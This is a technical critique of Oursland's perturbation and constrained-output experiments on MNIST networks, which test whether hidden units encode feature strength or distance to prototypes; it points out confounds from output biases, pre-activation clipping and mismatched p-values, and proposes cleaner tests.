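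The Abs networks probably held up better at 1% because their correct logits had wider leads, which take larger biases to overturn. Their average training loss was 0.0047, compared with 0.0610 for the ReLU networks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct digit of about 99.5% and 94%. The sizes of the biases would also matter, but the paper doesn't report them.

Scaling cannot test whether hidden units detect features by firing strongly or measure distances to prototypes. It leaves every threshold in place and multiplies strengths and distances by the same factor, so both kinds of unit would produce the same flat results.

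### Relative and absolute strength

The strength reading doesn't need absolute size, because the next layer's weights can compensate for a change in any one unit's scale. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this exact symmetry. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning (removing units that a network can do without), shows that such rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of units by the variance of their activations. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weight vector gives a quantity that rescaling doesn't change. A careful version of the strength reading would also use relative measures, such as whether an activation is large for that unit or has a large effect on the logits compared with other units. Oursland's scaling preserves both comparisons. For example, a unit at 90% of its maximum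 before scaling is at 90% of its new maximum afterwards.

Oursland anticipated this reply, writing that if the relative values of units carry the information, the account begins to sound suspiciously like a distance metric. But relative values don't have to be distances. Doubling every candidate's votes doesn't change who wins an election, even though votes don't measure distance.

Multiplying different units by different factors would change their relative values and probably reduce accuracy. The result wouldn't favour either reading, because the factors would also distort the distances that the next layer receives.

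### Log-softmax

Oursland offered a different explanation for the stable accuracy. Cross-entropy loss includes log-softmax, which takes the logarithm of the softmax probabilities. He suggested that this operation renormalises the outputs and so may hide the effect of scaling on strength.

Log-softmax subtracts the same number from every logit, so it cancels any number added to all of them but not a factor that multiplies all of them. For two classes with logits of 6 and 4, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. With logits of 0.6 and 0.4 the probability is 0.55, and with 60 and 40 it is practically 1. These changes would affect the loss but not accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest. Log-softmax doesn't affect accuracy either, because it keeps the logits in the same order.

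Practitioners correct overconfident classifiers by temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by one positive number. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, this changes the probabilities but preserves the accuracy. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), rescaling the activations that enter a softmax classifier's layer is the same as changing the temperature if the layer has no bias.

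Oursland recognized that log-softmax could not explain why accuracy fell at very small scales, and suggested a "complex interplay" between scaling and different types of features. The output biases explain both the stability and the fall without reference to features.

### Clipping

Clipping is a better test because it changes the activations' relative sizes. Oursland capped each unit's activation at a percentage of its maximum. With a cap of 2, pre-activations of 4 and 10 both produce an activation of 2, so the next layer receives the same value for both.

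| Cap (% of maximum) | ReLU accuracy (%) | Abs accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| 75% | 98.33 | 99.98 |
| 50% | 98.14 | 99.60 |
| 40% | 97.74 | 98.70 |
| 30% | 96.67 | 96.11 |
| 20% | 93.84 | 88.55 |
| 10% | 87.56 | 71.05 |
| 5% | 82.57 | 60.13 |
| 1% | 75.93 | 52.90 |

Oursland's discussion describes a cap at half the maximum as the 50th percentile, but the two are different. A cap at the 50th percentile would affect half of a unit's activations, whereas a cap at half the maximum affects only those above half the unit's largest activation, which a few unusual images may determine.

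The paper doesn't report how many activations each cap affected, but we can estimate this roughly by assuming that a ReLU unit's pre-activations follow a bell curve centred on its threshold. Over MNIST's 60,000 training images, the largest would be a little more than four standard deviations above the threshold. A cap at half the maximum would then affect only about 4% of the unit's non-zero activations. A cap at 20% of the maximum would affect about 40% of them, a cap at 10% about two thirds, and a cap at 1% nearly all. Real units won't follow this curve exactly, but a cap of 50% or more probably left most activations unchanged. The small losses in the upper rows are therefore weak evidence about large activations in general.

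In the 20% row, the cap leaves every activation in the bottom fifth of a ReLU unit's range unchanged, including all those close to the threshold. The ReLU networks' error rate still rises from 1.67% to 6.16%. If the networks used only the information in activations near the threshold, this cap would not have raised their error rate.

But the ReLU networks still classify 87.56% of the images correctly with a cap of 10%. For most images, they don't seem to need the differences among moderate and large activations. Oursland wrote that distinguishing between very high activations might not be critical, and that his strength tests gave less conclusive evidence than his distance tests.

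Even a perfect score under clipping would be consistent with both the strength reading and the distance reading. A clipped activation is still the largest the unit can now produce, so on the strength reading it can still signal that a feature is present. The network loses only the information about how strongly the feature is present, and that loss could be harmless if activity simply means presence, as in McCulloch and Pitts's model. On the distance reading, a clipped unit still shows that the input is far away, though not how far.

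(Removing large activations altogether is a harsher test, and researchers have tried it on much larger models.)

### Output biases again, and the uncapped side of Abs

Clipping also makes activations smaller, so the output biases have relatively more influence here too. A 1% cap and scaling all activations to 1% both limit each ReLU unit to 1% of its maximum output, and they give similar accuracies, 75.93% and 75.33% respectively. Much of the drop in accuracy under the tightest caps could therefore come from the biases rather than from losing the differences between large activations.

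The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the biases caused. Scaling to 1% shrinks an activation at 20% of the maximum to 0.2%, while a 1% cap shrinks it only to 1%. Typical activations are larger under the cap, so the biases should matter less there. Clipping also erases differences between activations, which probably accounts for some of the fall. A cleaner experiment would clip the activations and then multiply them back up to their original average size, or use networks without output biases, such as Oursland's from February 2025.

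For the Abs networks, the biases can explain very little of the result, because scaling to 1% lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, while a 1% cap lowered it by 47. The more likely cause is where Oursland applied the cap. His formula takes the minimum before the activation function, and Valle, whose review cites line numbers in the released code, also describes the perturbations as acting before it. A minimum only limits values from above, so large negative pre-activations pass through unchanged, and Abs then turns them into large positive outputs.

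The following table shows the effect of a cap of 2.

| Pre-activation z | ReLU, capped | Abs, capped before the activation function | Abs, capped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Whether clipping comes before or after the activation function doesn't matter for ReLU, because negative pre-activations become zero either way, but it matters a great deal for Abs. Pre-activations of −10 and 10 used to produce the same output, and the last layer learned its weights from those equal outputs. With pre-activations capped at 2, they produce 10 and 2. If a unit's threshold runs through the middle of the data, as Oursland expects of Abs units, roughly half of the large activations keep their size while the others shrink to the cap.

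The Abs column therefore shows what happens when the two sides of each unit no longer match, not what happens when a network loses its large activations. Abs networks do worse than ReLU networks at every cap of 30% or below, but this is not good evidence that they rely more on large values. A fair comparison would apply the cap after the activation function.

### The p-values

Oursland reports that accuracy did not change significantly (p > 0.05) for scales from 10% to 200% or for caps of 50% and above. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. He argues that the high p-values support his hypothesis, but a non-significant result at most fails to show an effect.

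The tables in the paper's appendix contradict the text. For the ReLU networks, the p-value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ at a scale of 10% and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ at a cap of 50%. The clipping table even gives a p-value of 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the unperturbed ReLU networks, although comparing the baseline with itself should give a difference of zero and a p-value of 1.

The tests must therefore have compared each accuracy with something other than the baseline. In the clipping table, the t-statistics, which measure each difference relative to the variation between runs, change sign between the caps of 30% and 40%, so the comparison value for the ReLU networks lies between 96.67% and 97.74%. The average accuracy over all the caps he tried would fit, but this is only a guess.

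The mistake doesn't affect the scaling result, which follows from the algebra, but it means the published tests can't show whether the small drops in accuracy under mild clipping were due to chance. For the ReLU networks, accuracy was 0.19 percentage points lower at a cap of 50%, or about 114 of the 60,000 training images. A suitable test would compare each of the 20 networks before and after clipping.

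## Moving the units' thresholds: offsets

Scaling and clipping leave each unit's threshold unchanged. Oursland's third perturbation moves the threshold by adding a constant, the offset, to every hidden unit's pre-activation. The networks performed much worse under this change than under the other two, and Oursland treats this result as his main evidence that the networks rely on distances.

He expected the features that matter to lie close to the units' thresholds, so moving the thresholds away from them should make the network fail. He also wanted large activations to stay where they were, so he paired each offset with a change of scale. Each offset is a percentage of that unit's range of outputs over the training images.

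| Offset (% of range) | ReLU accuracy (%) | Abs accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −200% | 18.77 | 11.04 |
| −100% | 41.68 | 12.60 |
| −50% | 72.90 | 21.78 |
| −25% | 90.24 | 49.03 |
| −10% | 96.55 | 86.25 |
| −5% | 97.78 | 95.49 |
| −1% | 98.31 | 99.82 |
| No offset | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| +1% | 98.26 | 99.81 |
| +5% | 97.62 | 95.00 |
| +10% | 96.31 | 81.40 |
| +25% | 81.60 | 23.43 |
| +50% | 32.54 | 11.14 |
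| +100% | 9.41 | 9.78 |

Guessing would give about 10%. The Abs networks start ahead, but an offset of 3% in either direction is enough to put them behind the ReLU networks, and at +25% they get fewer than a quarter of the images right. (The p-values have the same fault as those for clipping, since even the row with no offset differs "significantly" from the baseline, but effects this large hardly need a significance test.)

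### Oursland's explanation

Oursland imagines five groups of images, a to e, ordered from low to high by one unit's pre-activation. A ReLU unit has its threshold just above group c, so it outputs zero for a, b and c. If the output is read as a distance, zero is the smallest possible value, so the unit accepts all three groups. An Abs unit has its threshold through the middle of c, so only c gets the smallest outputs.

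If the ReLU unit's threshold moves below c, the unit still accepts a and b. A small upward move changes nothing, because no group lies there. Moving the Abs unit's threshold down to b makes the unit select b instead of c. Moving it up to the gap between c and d gives those two groups the smallest outputs, though neither lies on the threshold. Oursland counts this as selecting nothing. An offset can therefore make the ReLU unit lose one of its three groups and the Abs unit lose its only group, which would explain why the Abs networks are more fragile.

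The signs in this explanation seem to be the reverse of those in the table. Oursland describes a negative offset as lowering the threshold, but subtracting 2 from every pre-activation raises it to where z was originally 2. This doesn't affect his general point.

A bigger worry is that being "accepted" by a unit no longer implies being close to its threshold. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* explicitly takes the whole half-space where a ReLU unit outputs zero as the unit's prototype, so an image with a pre-activation of −10 matches as well as one at −0.1. In October 2024, Oursland had himself raised a related problem for output layers, where it makes little sense for most outputs to be zero if zero is the strongest signal. The same problem arises in any hidden layer where most ReLU units are off for a typical image.

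### Can the result rule out strength?

Oursland concedes that it can't, since strength has no agreed definition, but argues that the missing definition is itself a reason for doubt. He writes that a linear measure of strength would imply a complement to the principal component, a "principal disponent" with an antivector, an antivalue and an unmean. He compares the search for it to looking for Bigfoot.

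Log-odds are a fairly ordinary candidate, though. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's Gaussian model of a ReLU unit, the probability that an input belongs to the "on" cloud is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is the log-odds of belonging to that cloud, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the input belongs to the probability that it doesn't. These log-odds are linear in the input, because z = w·x + b, and larger values mean more confidence, which is close to what most people mean by strength. The model doesn't show that trained units compute log-odds for meaningful features, but the fitted Mahalanobis component has the same limitation.

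### An offset also changes the activations

Adding a constant c to a pre-activation is the same as adding c to the unit's bias. For the unit with weights 3 and 4 and a bias of −10, an offset of 5 moves the threshold a distance of 1, from the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 to the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The offset changes both the input's distance from the threshold and the strength of the unit's output, which rises from 10 to 15 for the input (4, 2).

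Oursland's change of scale was supposed to prevent this for large activations. For a percentage p and a range r, the paper prints

scale = (1 − p)·r, offset = p·r.

This can't be quite right, because p = 0 ought to leave the network alone, and the printed formula multiplies every pre-activation by r instead. If the extra r in the scale is a slip, the perturbed pre-activation is

(1 − p)·z + p·r,

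which equals z when p = 0. It also keeps an activation of r exactly where it was, as Oursland intended.

The Abs results are some evidence that he did rescale by 1 − p. Under this formula the new threshold lies where z = −p·r/(1 − p), so equal positive and negative percentages move it by unequal amounts. An Abs unit with data spread evenly on both sides should be affected mostly by how far the threshold moves, and much less by the direction.

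| Distance the threshold moves | Offset | Abs accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 r | −10% | 86.25 |
| 0.11 r | +10% | 81.40 |
| 0.20 r | −25% | 49.03 |
| 0.33 r | +25% | 23.43 |
| 0.33 r | −50% | 21.78 |
| 0.50 r | −100% | 12.60 |

Sorted this way, the accuracies fall steadily, and the two offsets that move the threshold by a third of r have nearly the same effect. A plain offset without rescaling would not explain why accuracy is 49.03% at −25% but 23.43% at +25%.

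However, the rescaling protects only activations near the top of the range, because it changes a pre-activation z by p·(r − z), so z moves more the further it is below r. With r = 10, a ReLU unit's outputs change as follows:

| Original z | ReLU output, no offset | ReLU output, +25% | ReLU output, −25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

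An input changes sides only in the last row at +25% and the third row at −25%. In the second row, the input stays on the same side, but the activation still changes by a quarter.

### A network that fails without any threshold crossing

Suppose a ReLU network has two hidden units, with pre-activations of 3 and 1 for some image. The logit for class A is the first unit's output, and the logit for class B is twice the second unit's output plus a bias of 0.5. The logits are then 3 and 2.5, so the network predicts class A.

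Adding 1 to both pre-activations makes them 4 and 2. Class A's logit is then 4 and class B's is 4.5, so the prediction changes to B. Both units stay on, so neither threshold has moved past the image.

Scaling by s, by contrast, gives logits of 3s for A and 2s + 0.5 for B, so A stays ahead at any scale above 0.5. Oursland's tests would therefore show that this network is robust to scaling and sensitive to offsets, and by his reasoning, that would mean it uses distances. But the two units could be ordinary detectors whose outputs count as evidence for A and for B. The offset produces the wrong answer because B's unit has twice the weight of A's, so the offset adds more false evidence for B.

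The inference still fails when the change of scale is included. If both units have a range of 4, the full formula gives logits of 3 + p for class A and 2.5 + 6p for class B, so B wins at any offset p above 10%.

The same happens in a larger layer. As long as the same ReLU units stay on, adding c to each of them raises a class's logit by c times the sum of that class's weights from those units. Training doesn't include such offsets, so there is no particular reason for this sum to be equal for all ten digits. Scaling, by contrast, multiplies the units' contributions to every logit by the same factor, so it can change the order of the logits only if the output biases differ.

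### Ten per cent of what?

Oursland compares offsets and scalings by percentage, but the percentages are of different quantities. Scaling an activation to 90% changes it by a tenth of its own value, while an offset of 10% changes it by a tenth of the unit's whole range, which depends on the most extreme images in the training set. For an activation of 1 in a unit with a range of 10, the scaling changes the activation by 0.1 and the offset changes it by 1. Most activations probably lie well below the maximum, so for them an offset is a much larger disturbance than a scaling by the same percentage.

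The offset also shifts all 128 units in the same direction at once, so small effects can add up. If 50 active units have weights into the logit for 8 that are on average 0.02 larger than their weights into the logit for 3, adding 1 to each unit raises the logit for 8 by 1 relative to the logit for 3. Each unit contributes only 0.02 of that on average. Giving each unit's offset a random sign would show how much of the damage comes from this accumulation.

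The largest positive offsets no longer test the effect of closeness to thresholds. At +50%, the thresholds move down by the full range r, so hardly any image is left near one, and most ReLU units are probably on for every image. At +100%, the formula multiplies z by zero, so every unit outputs its own r for every image. The network then gives the same answer every time, and its accuracy is the share of training images that show that digit. The accuracies of 9.41% and 9.78% are what one would expect in this case.

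An offset of −1% lowers the Abs networks' accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, but their error rate rises nearly twentyfold, from about 0.01% to 0.18%. The networks could be relying on fine differences close to the threshold, or the rise could reflect their very close fit to the training images. Running the offsets on the test images as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Why Abs networks do worse

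The formulas for the two activation functions suggest that offsets will harm Abs networks more. An offset of +1, with no change of scale, changes the outputs as follows.

| Original z | ReLU before | ReLU after | Abs before | Abs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The offset does not change the output of a ReLU unit that is well below its threshold. An Abs unit has no such flat region, and the offset raises its output on one side of the threshold and lowers it on the other. As with clipping, the two sides no longer match. The images at −4 and 4 used to produce the same activation and now produce 3 and 5. Across a whole layer, the errors vary from image to image, so no fixed correction to the ten output biases could repair them.

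This is compatible with Oursland's suggestion that Abs networks rely on precise measurements of distance while ReLU networks combine many features. But it would happen to any network trained with equal outputs on both sides of the threshold, even one in which large values of |z| were informative. The difference between the two activation functions is therefore weak evidence about which reading is right.

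### Valle's review and the later citations

Oursland posted the paper on Qeios, a platform for preprints and open peer review, in December 2024. Marcos Eduardo Valle, of the Universidade Estadual de Campinas in Brazil, reviewed it there on 5 February 2025. Valle found the topic intriguing and agreed that performance tends to fall faster under offsets than under scaling or clipping. He objected mainly that the paper needed more mathematical rigour, starting with clearer definitions.

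More specifically, Valle noted that the paper gives 784 hidden units while the code has 128, and that the work relies on a single hidden layer. He couldn't tell whether the scale was (1 − p)·r or simply p, and he couldn't find the values of r that Oursland used. He noticed that the text gives a range of 1% to 1000% for scaling and clipping, while the graph runs from 0% to 120%. He also asked how Oursland had produced the diagrams of the five groups.

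The paper gives (1 − p)·r for the offset test and p for the scaling test, which explains part of the confusion about the scale. Valle was still right to be suspicious of the first formula. The missing values of r matter more, because without them nobody can say how large a 10% offset was compared with a typical activation. The mismatch between 784 and 128 looks like a slip in notation (784 is the number of pixels). It makes the description less trustworthy but doesn't change the argument about what an offset can show.

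No other review, published reply or independent replication seems to have appeared. Sciety, which gathers reviews of preprints, lists no activity for Oursland's paper, but it also omits Valle's review, so this is only weak evidence.

Oursland has continued to rely on the result, citing it in February 2025 as showing that distance metrics play a fundamental role in how networks process information. The July 2026 revision of *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM* still describes the perturbation study as a direct test of the distance hypothesis, although Oursland remarks in the same section that the computation is the same under either reading. A direct test would need the two readings to predict different accuracies under an offset, but the two-unit example shows that they can predict the same accuracy.

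### Tests that would separate thresholds from values

The designs in this part are original to this reference, not taken from published experiments. All of them could use the networks Oursland has already trained. An offset changes both which inputs turn a unit on and how large its output is, and the designs aim to separate these two effects.

For a ReLU unit, one can move the cut and keep the surviving values by using

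z·1[z > t],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. With t = 1, a unit stays off until its pre-activation exceeds 1, and then outputs z unchanged. The opposite test keeps the cut and changes the values:

(z + c)·1[z > 0].

With c = 1, every active unit's output rises by 1 and every inactive unit stays off. The table compares these increases with ordinary offsets of the same size and leaves out the change of scale.

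| Original z | ReLU output | Offset −1 | Cut moved to 1, values kept | Offset +1 | Cut kept, values raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If raising the values alone does about as much damage as the full positive offset, the moved thresholds were not the main cause of the failures. If it does little damage, the units that the full offset turned on are the more likely cause. In the two-unit example, raising the values alone makes B win. Moving the threshold to 0.5 changes nothing, because both units are already above it.

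A large fall in accuracy from moving the cut a short way would be better evidence for the distance reading than anything in the original experiment, since it would show that the network needs the activations just above the threshold. It wouldn't settle the matter. A weak sign that a feature is present can be useful too, and deleting it would hurt a strength-based network. The cut also has to stay small, or the test starts to remove moderate activations and leaves large jumps in the unit's output. (Whether the on/off pattern is enough without any values is a separate question, which needs its own experiments.)

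Abs networks allow a neater comparison, between |z + c|, which moves the threshold, and |z| + c, which leaves it in place and adds the same constant to the unit's output for every image. The constants in |z| + c add a fixed amount to each logit, so subtracting that amount from the output biases cancels them exactly. With |z + c|, one could readjust the ten output biases on the training images and measure how much accuracy returns. A fixed shift in each logit can't explain any loss that remains. The same readjustment is worth trying on the ReLU networks. In the two-unit example, lowering B's bias from 0.5 to −0.5 after the offset puts A ahead again, 4 to 3.5.

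Another useful control multiplies each unit's activation by a different positive factor, which changes the units' relative strengths but keeps their thresholds in place. With factors of 0.8 and 1.5, the activations 3 and 1 become 2.4 and 1.5, and B wins by 3.5 to 2.4. A fall in accuracy wouldn't favour either reading, but it would show how much damage changed activations can do when no threshold moves, a comparison that Oursland's argument lacks.

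All of these tests need a fairer measure of a perturbation's size than a percentage. One could choose perturbations that change the differences between logits by the same average amount. In the two-unit example, A leads by 0.5, and the offset of 1 puts A behind by 0.5, a change of 1. Scaling changes the lead by 1 only if it doubles both activations, which puts A further ahead, or shrinks them to zero, which makes B win.

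The perturbations' effects on the logits must be matched on average over many images. If two perturbations changed every logit difference by the same amount on every image, they would produce identical predictions, leaving no difference in errors to compare. One could add random noise only to activations in the lowest part of each unit's range, then only to those in the highest part, adjusting the noise until both versions moved the logits equally on average. If noise in the lowest part caused clearly more errors, including on test images, that would support Oursland's claim about features near the thresholds.

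## Training networks that are forced to use one or the other

Perturbing a trained network changes strengths and distances together. In February 2025, Oursland instead built networks to classify MNIST digits and compared how well they learned. Some could indicate the digit only by their largest output, and others only by their smallest. If networks tend to use distances, those that use the smallest output should do better.

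### The six networks

The networks are the same size as the ones he had perturbed. In the two baseline networks, the last layer's ten weighted sums are the logits, and they can be positive or negative. The other four also apply the hidden layer's activation function to these sums, so none of the results are negative. Two of those four networks then reverse the signs of the results.

| Network | Hidden units | Logits, where z is the weighted sum | Predicted digit |
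|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | z | largest z |
| ReLU2 | ReLU | ReLU(z) | largest ReLU(z) |
| ReLU2-Neg | ReLU | −ReLU(z) | smallest ReLU(z) |
| Abs | Abs | z | largest z |
| Abs2 | Abs | \|z\| | largest \|z\| |
| Abs2-Neg | Abs | −\|z\| | smallest \|z\| |

Cross-entropy always rewards a large logit for the correct digit. If ReLU(z) is 2 for the "3" output and 7 for the "8" output, ReLU2 predicts an 8. ReLU2-Neg turns the same values into −2 and −7, so it predicts a 3. ReLU2 and Abs2 therefore have to learn strength outputs, which are largest for the correct digit, while the negated networks have to learn distance outputs, which are smallest for the correct digit before negation.

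Oursland left out the output biases because a network could use them to get around the constraint. With a bias of 10, an output could be 10 − d, where d is a distance, so a small distance would produce a large output.

He trained each network 20 times, for 5,000 full-batch epochs. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| | ReLU | Abs |
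|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 96.62 (0.17) | 95.87 (0.22) |
| Largest output wins | 56.31 (19.31) | 95.95 (0.17) |
| Smallest output wins | 96.46 (0.17) | 92.25 (2.07) |

The ReLU networks do 40 percentage points better with distance outputs, and the Abs networks do almost 4 points better with strength outputs. If networks generally preferred distance, both types would have done better with distance outputs. Oursland admits that the Abs results complicate his hypothesis. He also trained versions with output biases and found the same pattern, with 39.94% for ReLU2, 94.92% for ReLU2-Neg, 95.38% for Abs2 and 90.53% for Abs2-Neg.

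The case for distance therefore depends almost entirely on why ReLU2 failed.

### How the ReLU2 outputs die

During training, each image pushes the logit of its own digit up by 1 − p and every other logit down by p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that digit. The logit for "3" is therefore pushed up only by images of 3s and down by all the others, which are about nine images in ten. Oursland blames this imbalance, arguing that lowering the "3" logit on images of other digits also lowers it on images of 3s, because the digits overlap in the space of hidden activations.

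The algebra supports the part about overlap. When training on an image with hidden activations h pushes an output down, the output's weights change by a negative multiple of h. The output's weighted sum for another image, with activations h′, then changes by the same multiple of h·h′. ReLU activations are never negative, so h·h′ isn't either, and the push lowers the sum for every other image or leaves it unchanged.

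The imbalance in numbers isn't enough to explain the collapse, though, because the upward and downward pushes balance at the start of training. Each digit then has a probability of about 0.1, so out of 100 images, the 90 that aren't 3s each push the output for "3" down by 0.1 and the ten 3s each push it up by 0.9, for a total of 9 in each direction.

The second ReLU upsets this balance because it is flat below zero and so has no gradient there. When an output is off for an image, that image doesn't push the output up or down. Suppose the random starting weights leave the output for "3" off for all ten 3s but on for 30 of the other images. Those 30 images push the output down, and since no image pushes it up, it falls until it is off for every image. After that, no image can change its weights.

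This is a well-known problem with ReLU units. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero for the whole training set, and dead if it becomes inactive and stays that way. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), inactive ReLU units can become active again and rarely stay dead throughout training. In ReLU2, however, an inactive output can recover only if the other outputs happen to change the hidden layer in a way that reactivates that output.

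The end of a network also seems to be a risky place for a ReLU. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that units were on less and less often towards the output layer. Their analysis of a single unit suggests that dying units can slow down learning whatever the starting weights. (Oursland wasn't the first to put a ReLU at the very end: Agarap (2018), in *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units*, used one there in place of softmax.)

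A network with a dead output can't recognize that output's digit. Oursland reports that 33% of ReLU2's outputs were permanently inactive and that 53.5%, presumably including those, were active for fewer than 5% of images. A healthy output should be active for at least the 10% of images that show its digit. If the network fails on every digit assigned to the 53.5%, its accuracy should be about 46.5%, and the paper reports 47.20%. Dead outputs also explain why the runs differed so much, since each additional lost digit lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

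ReLU2-Neg has the same flat region, but its images push the outputs in the opposite directions. The 3s push the output for "3" down until it reaches zero, the best value it can have for them, and the other nine digits push it up. This output would die only if it were off for all nine of those digits, whereas a ReLU2 output loses its upward push as soon as it is off for its own digit. Random starting weights are much more likely to turn an output off for one digit than for all nine others.

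An Abs output can't die, because |z| still has a gradient when training pushes z below zero. Abs2 has to make the largest output win, just as ReLU2 does, and it matches its baseline. ReLU2 therefore collapses because the flat part of ReLU makes training fail, and its collapse is poor evidence that networks have difficulty deciding by how strongly units fire.

### Centers and anti-centers

Oursland explains the results in terms of prototypes. He supposes that each digit has an ideal center in the space of hidden activations and an "anti-center" among the other digits. If the network picks the digit with the smallest output, the threshold for "3" should pass near the center of the 3s, whereas if it picks the largest, the threshold should pass near the centers of the other digits, far from the 3s.

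On this account, ReLU2 fails because training pushes its thresholds toward the other digits and drives nearly everything below zero. The problem for Abs2-Neg is that a threshold in a 128-dimensional space has to pass through many points, and if each digit has only one very good center, the remaining points must be worse. Abs2 can use any of the nine other digits in each of the 128 dimensions. Oursland counts 9¹²⁸ possible arrangements and suggests that good choices in some dimensions make up for bad ones in others.

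He arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the paper doesn't test it by measuring where the thresholds lie. That would be easy to do by averaging the hidden activations for each digit and calculating how far each average is from each output's threshold. The count of 9¹²⁸ is also doubtful. A threshold is a single flat surface, so the network can't choose a digit in one dimension without affecting how the surface lies relative to all the others.

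Abs2-Neg's lower accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Its output for "3" has to be small for 3s on either side of the threshold, so the 3s must fit into a thin slab with the other digits outside it. In ReLU2-Neg, any input on one side of the threshold is accepted as a 3, which is much easier to arrange. Either way, the result fits poorly with the distance reading, because Abs measures distance from the threshold on both sides, yet training it to mark digits by small distances lowered its accuracy.

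### OffsetL2

Oursland's explanation suggested a remedy: give each digit a single reference point and measure the distance from that. He called the new layer OffsetL2. Its output for digit i is

yᵢ = ‖αᵢ ⊙ (x − μᵢ)‖,

where x is now the list of hidden activations, μᵢ is the digit's reference point, and αᵢ is a list of weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. For x = (5, 3), μ = (2, 1) and α = (1, 2), the differences are 3 and 2, the weighted differences are 3 and 4, and the output is 5. If none of the weights is zero, the output is zero only at μ itself, whereas an Abs output is zero along a whole surface.

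Training learns both μ and α. Oursland trained four such networks for 50,000 epochs and reported these accuracies in per cent.

| Hidden units | Largest output wins | Smallest output wins |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.33 (0.13) | 97.36 (0.14) |
| Abs | 97.61 (0.07) | 97.56 (0.09) |

Negation now makes almost no difference. Oursland treats this as strong support for his theory, because giving each digit an explicit reference point removed Abs2-Neg's disadvantage.

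The networks learned equally well with and without negation, which also counts against a preference for small outputs. Without negation, the network's outputs are distances, and it predicts the digit whose reference point is farthest away. A layer can therefore compute distances without treating small ones as matches.

The result for ReLU hidden units also helps explain ReLU2's poor result. Both networks have ReLU hidden units and non-negative outputs, and in both the largest output determines the prediction. The OffsetL2 version, whose last layer has no flat region, reaches 97.33%, compared with 56.31% for ReLU2. ReLU hidden units can evidently support strength outputs when those outputs keep a gradient.

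One reason both conventions work may be that the distance to a faraway reference point behaves like a weighted sum. On a line, the points 3 and 5 are 1,003 and 1,005 away from −1,000, but 997 and 995 away from 1,000, so the side on which the reference point lies determines whether the output rises or falls with x. OffsetL2 could therefore approximate an ordinary last layer under either convention. Showing that the reference points are prototypes would require checking whether they lie near the average activations of real digits.

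The higher accuracy is hard to attribute to distances alone. OffsetL2 has two parameters for each pair of hidden unit and digit, compared with one in an ordinary last layer, and it can draw curved boundaries between digits in the space of hidden activations. It may also have had ten times as much training as the networks it was compared with.

### Problems with the figures

That last uncertainty arises because the paper is inconsistent. Its table for 50,000 epochs includes the six original networks, but their figures are identical to those for 5,000 epochs, including ReLU2's standard deviation of 19.31. An experiment this unstable is very unlikely to give the same result to two decimal places when repeated with ten times the training. The 50,000-epoch table also labels most of these networks as having output biases, although the same figures appear elsewhere for networks without them.

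The paper's discussion gives another set of accuracies: 47.20% for ReLU2, 94.93% for ReLU2-Neg, 95.35% for Abs2 and 90.08% for Abs2-Neg. Apart from ReLU2, these are close to the results with output biases. Perhaps the main results came from the longer training and ended up in both tables. If so, the accuracy gap between networks with and without biases could be due to training time. That would weaken one of the two signs, discussed with the scaling test, that the November 2024 networks had output biases.

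The t-tests don't match the tables either. Oursland reports no significant difference between the ReLU and Abs baselines, with a t-statistic of 1.14, but the published means and standard deviations give a t-statistic of about 12 for 20 runs each. He also calls ReLU2-Neg statistically comparable to the ReLU baseline, even though he reports a t-statistic of −12.78 and a p-value below 0.001.

ReLU2's collapse and Abs2-Neg's lower accuracy appear in every version of the figures, so the main pattern is probably real. Differences of less than a percentage point deserve little confidence.

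### Harmonic loss

Independent work gives a better idea of what distance outputs can do. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced both the weighted sums of the last layer and the softmax. Their network measures the distance dᵢ from the activations entering the last layer to a learned vector wᵢ for each class, and gives class i the probability

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / (1/d₁ⁿ + 1/d₂ⁿ + …).

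The exponent n controls how much more probability the nearest class gets than the others. With n = 2 and distances of 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Doubling both distances leaves the probabilities unchanged.

An ordinary last layer also compares distances in a sense, but softmax brings the correct class's probability close to 1 only as its logit grows without limit. With harmonic loss, that probability reaches 1 when the distance to the class's vector is zero, so training has a fixed target. Baek and colleagues expected each vector to settle at the center of its class.

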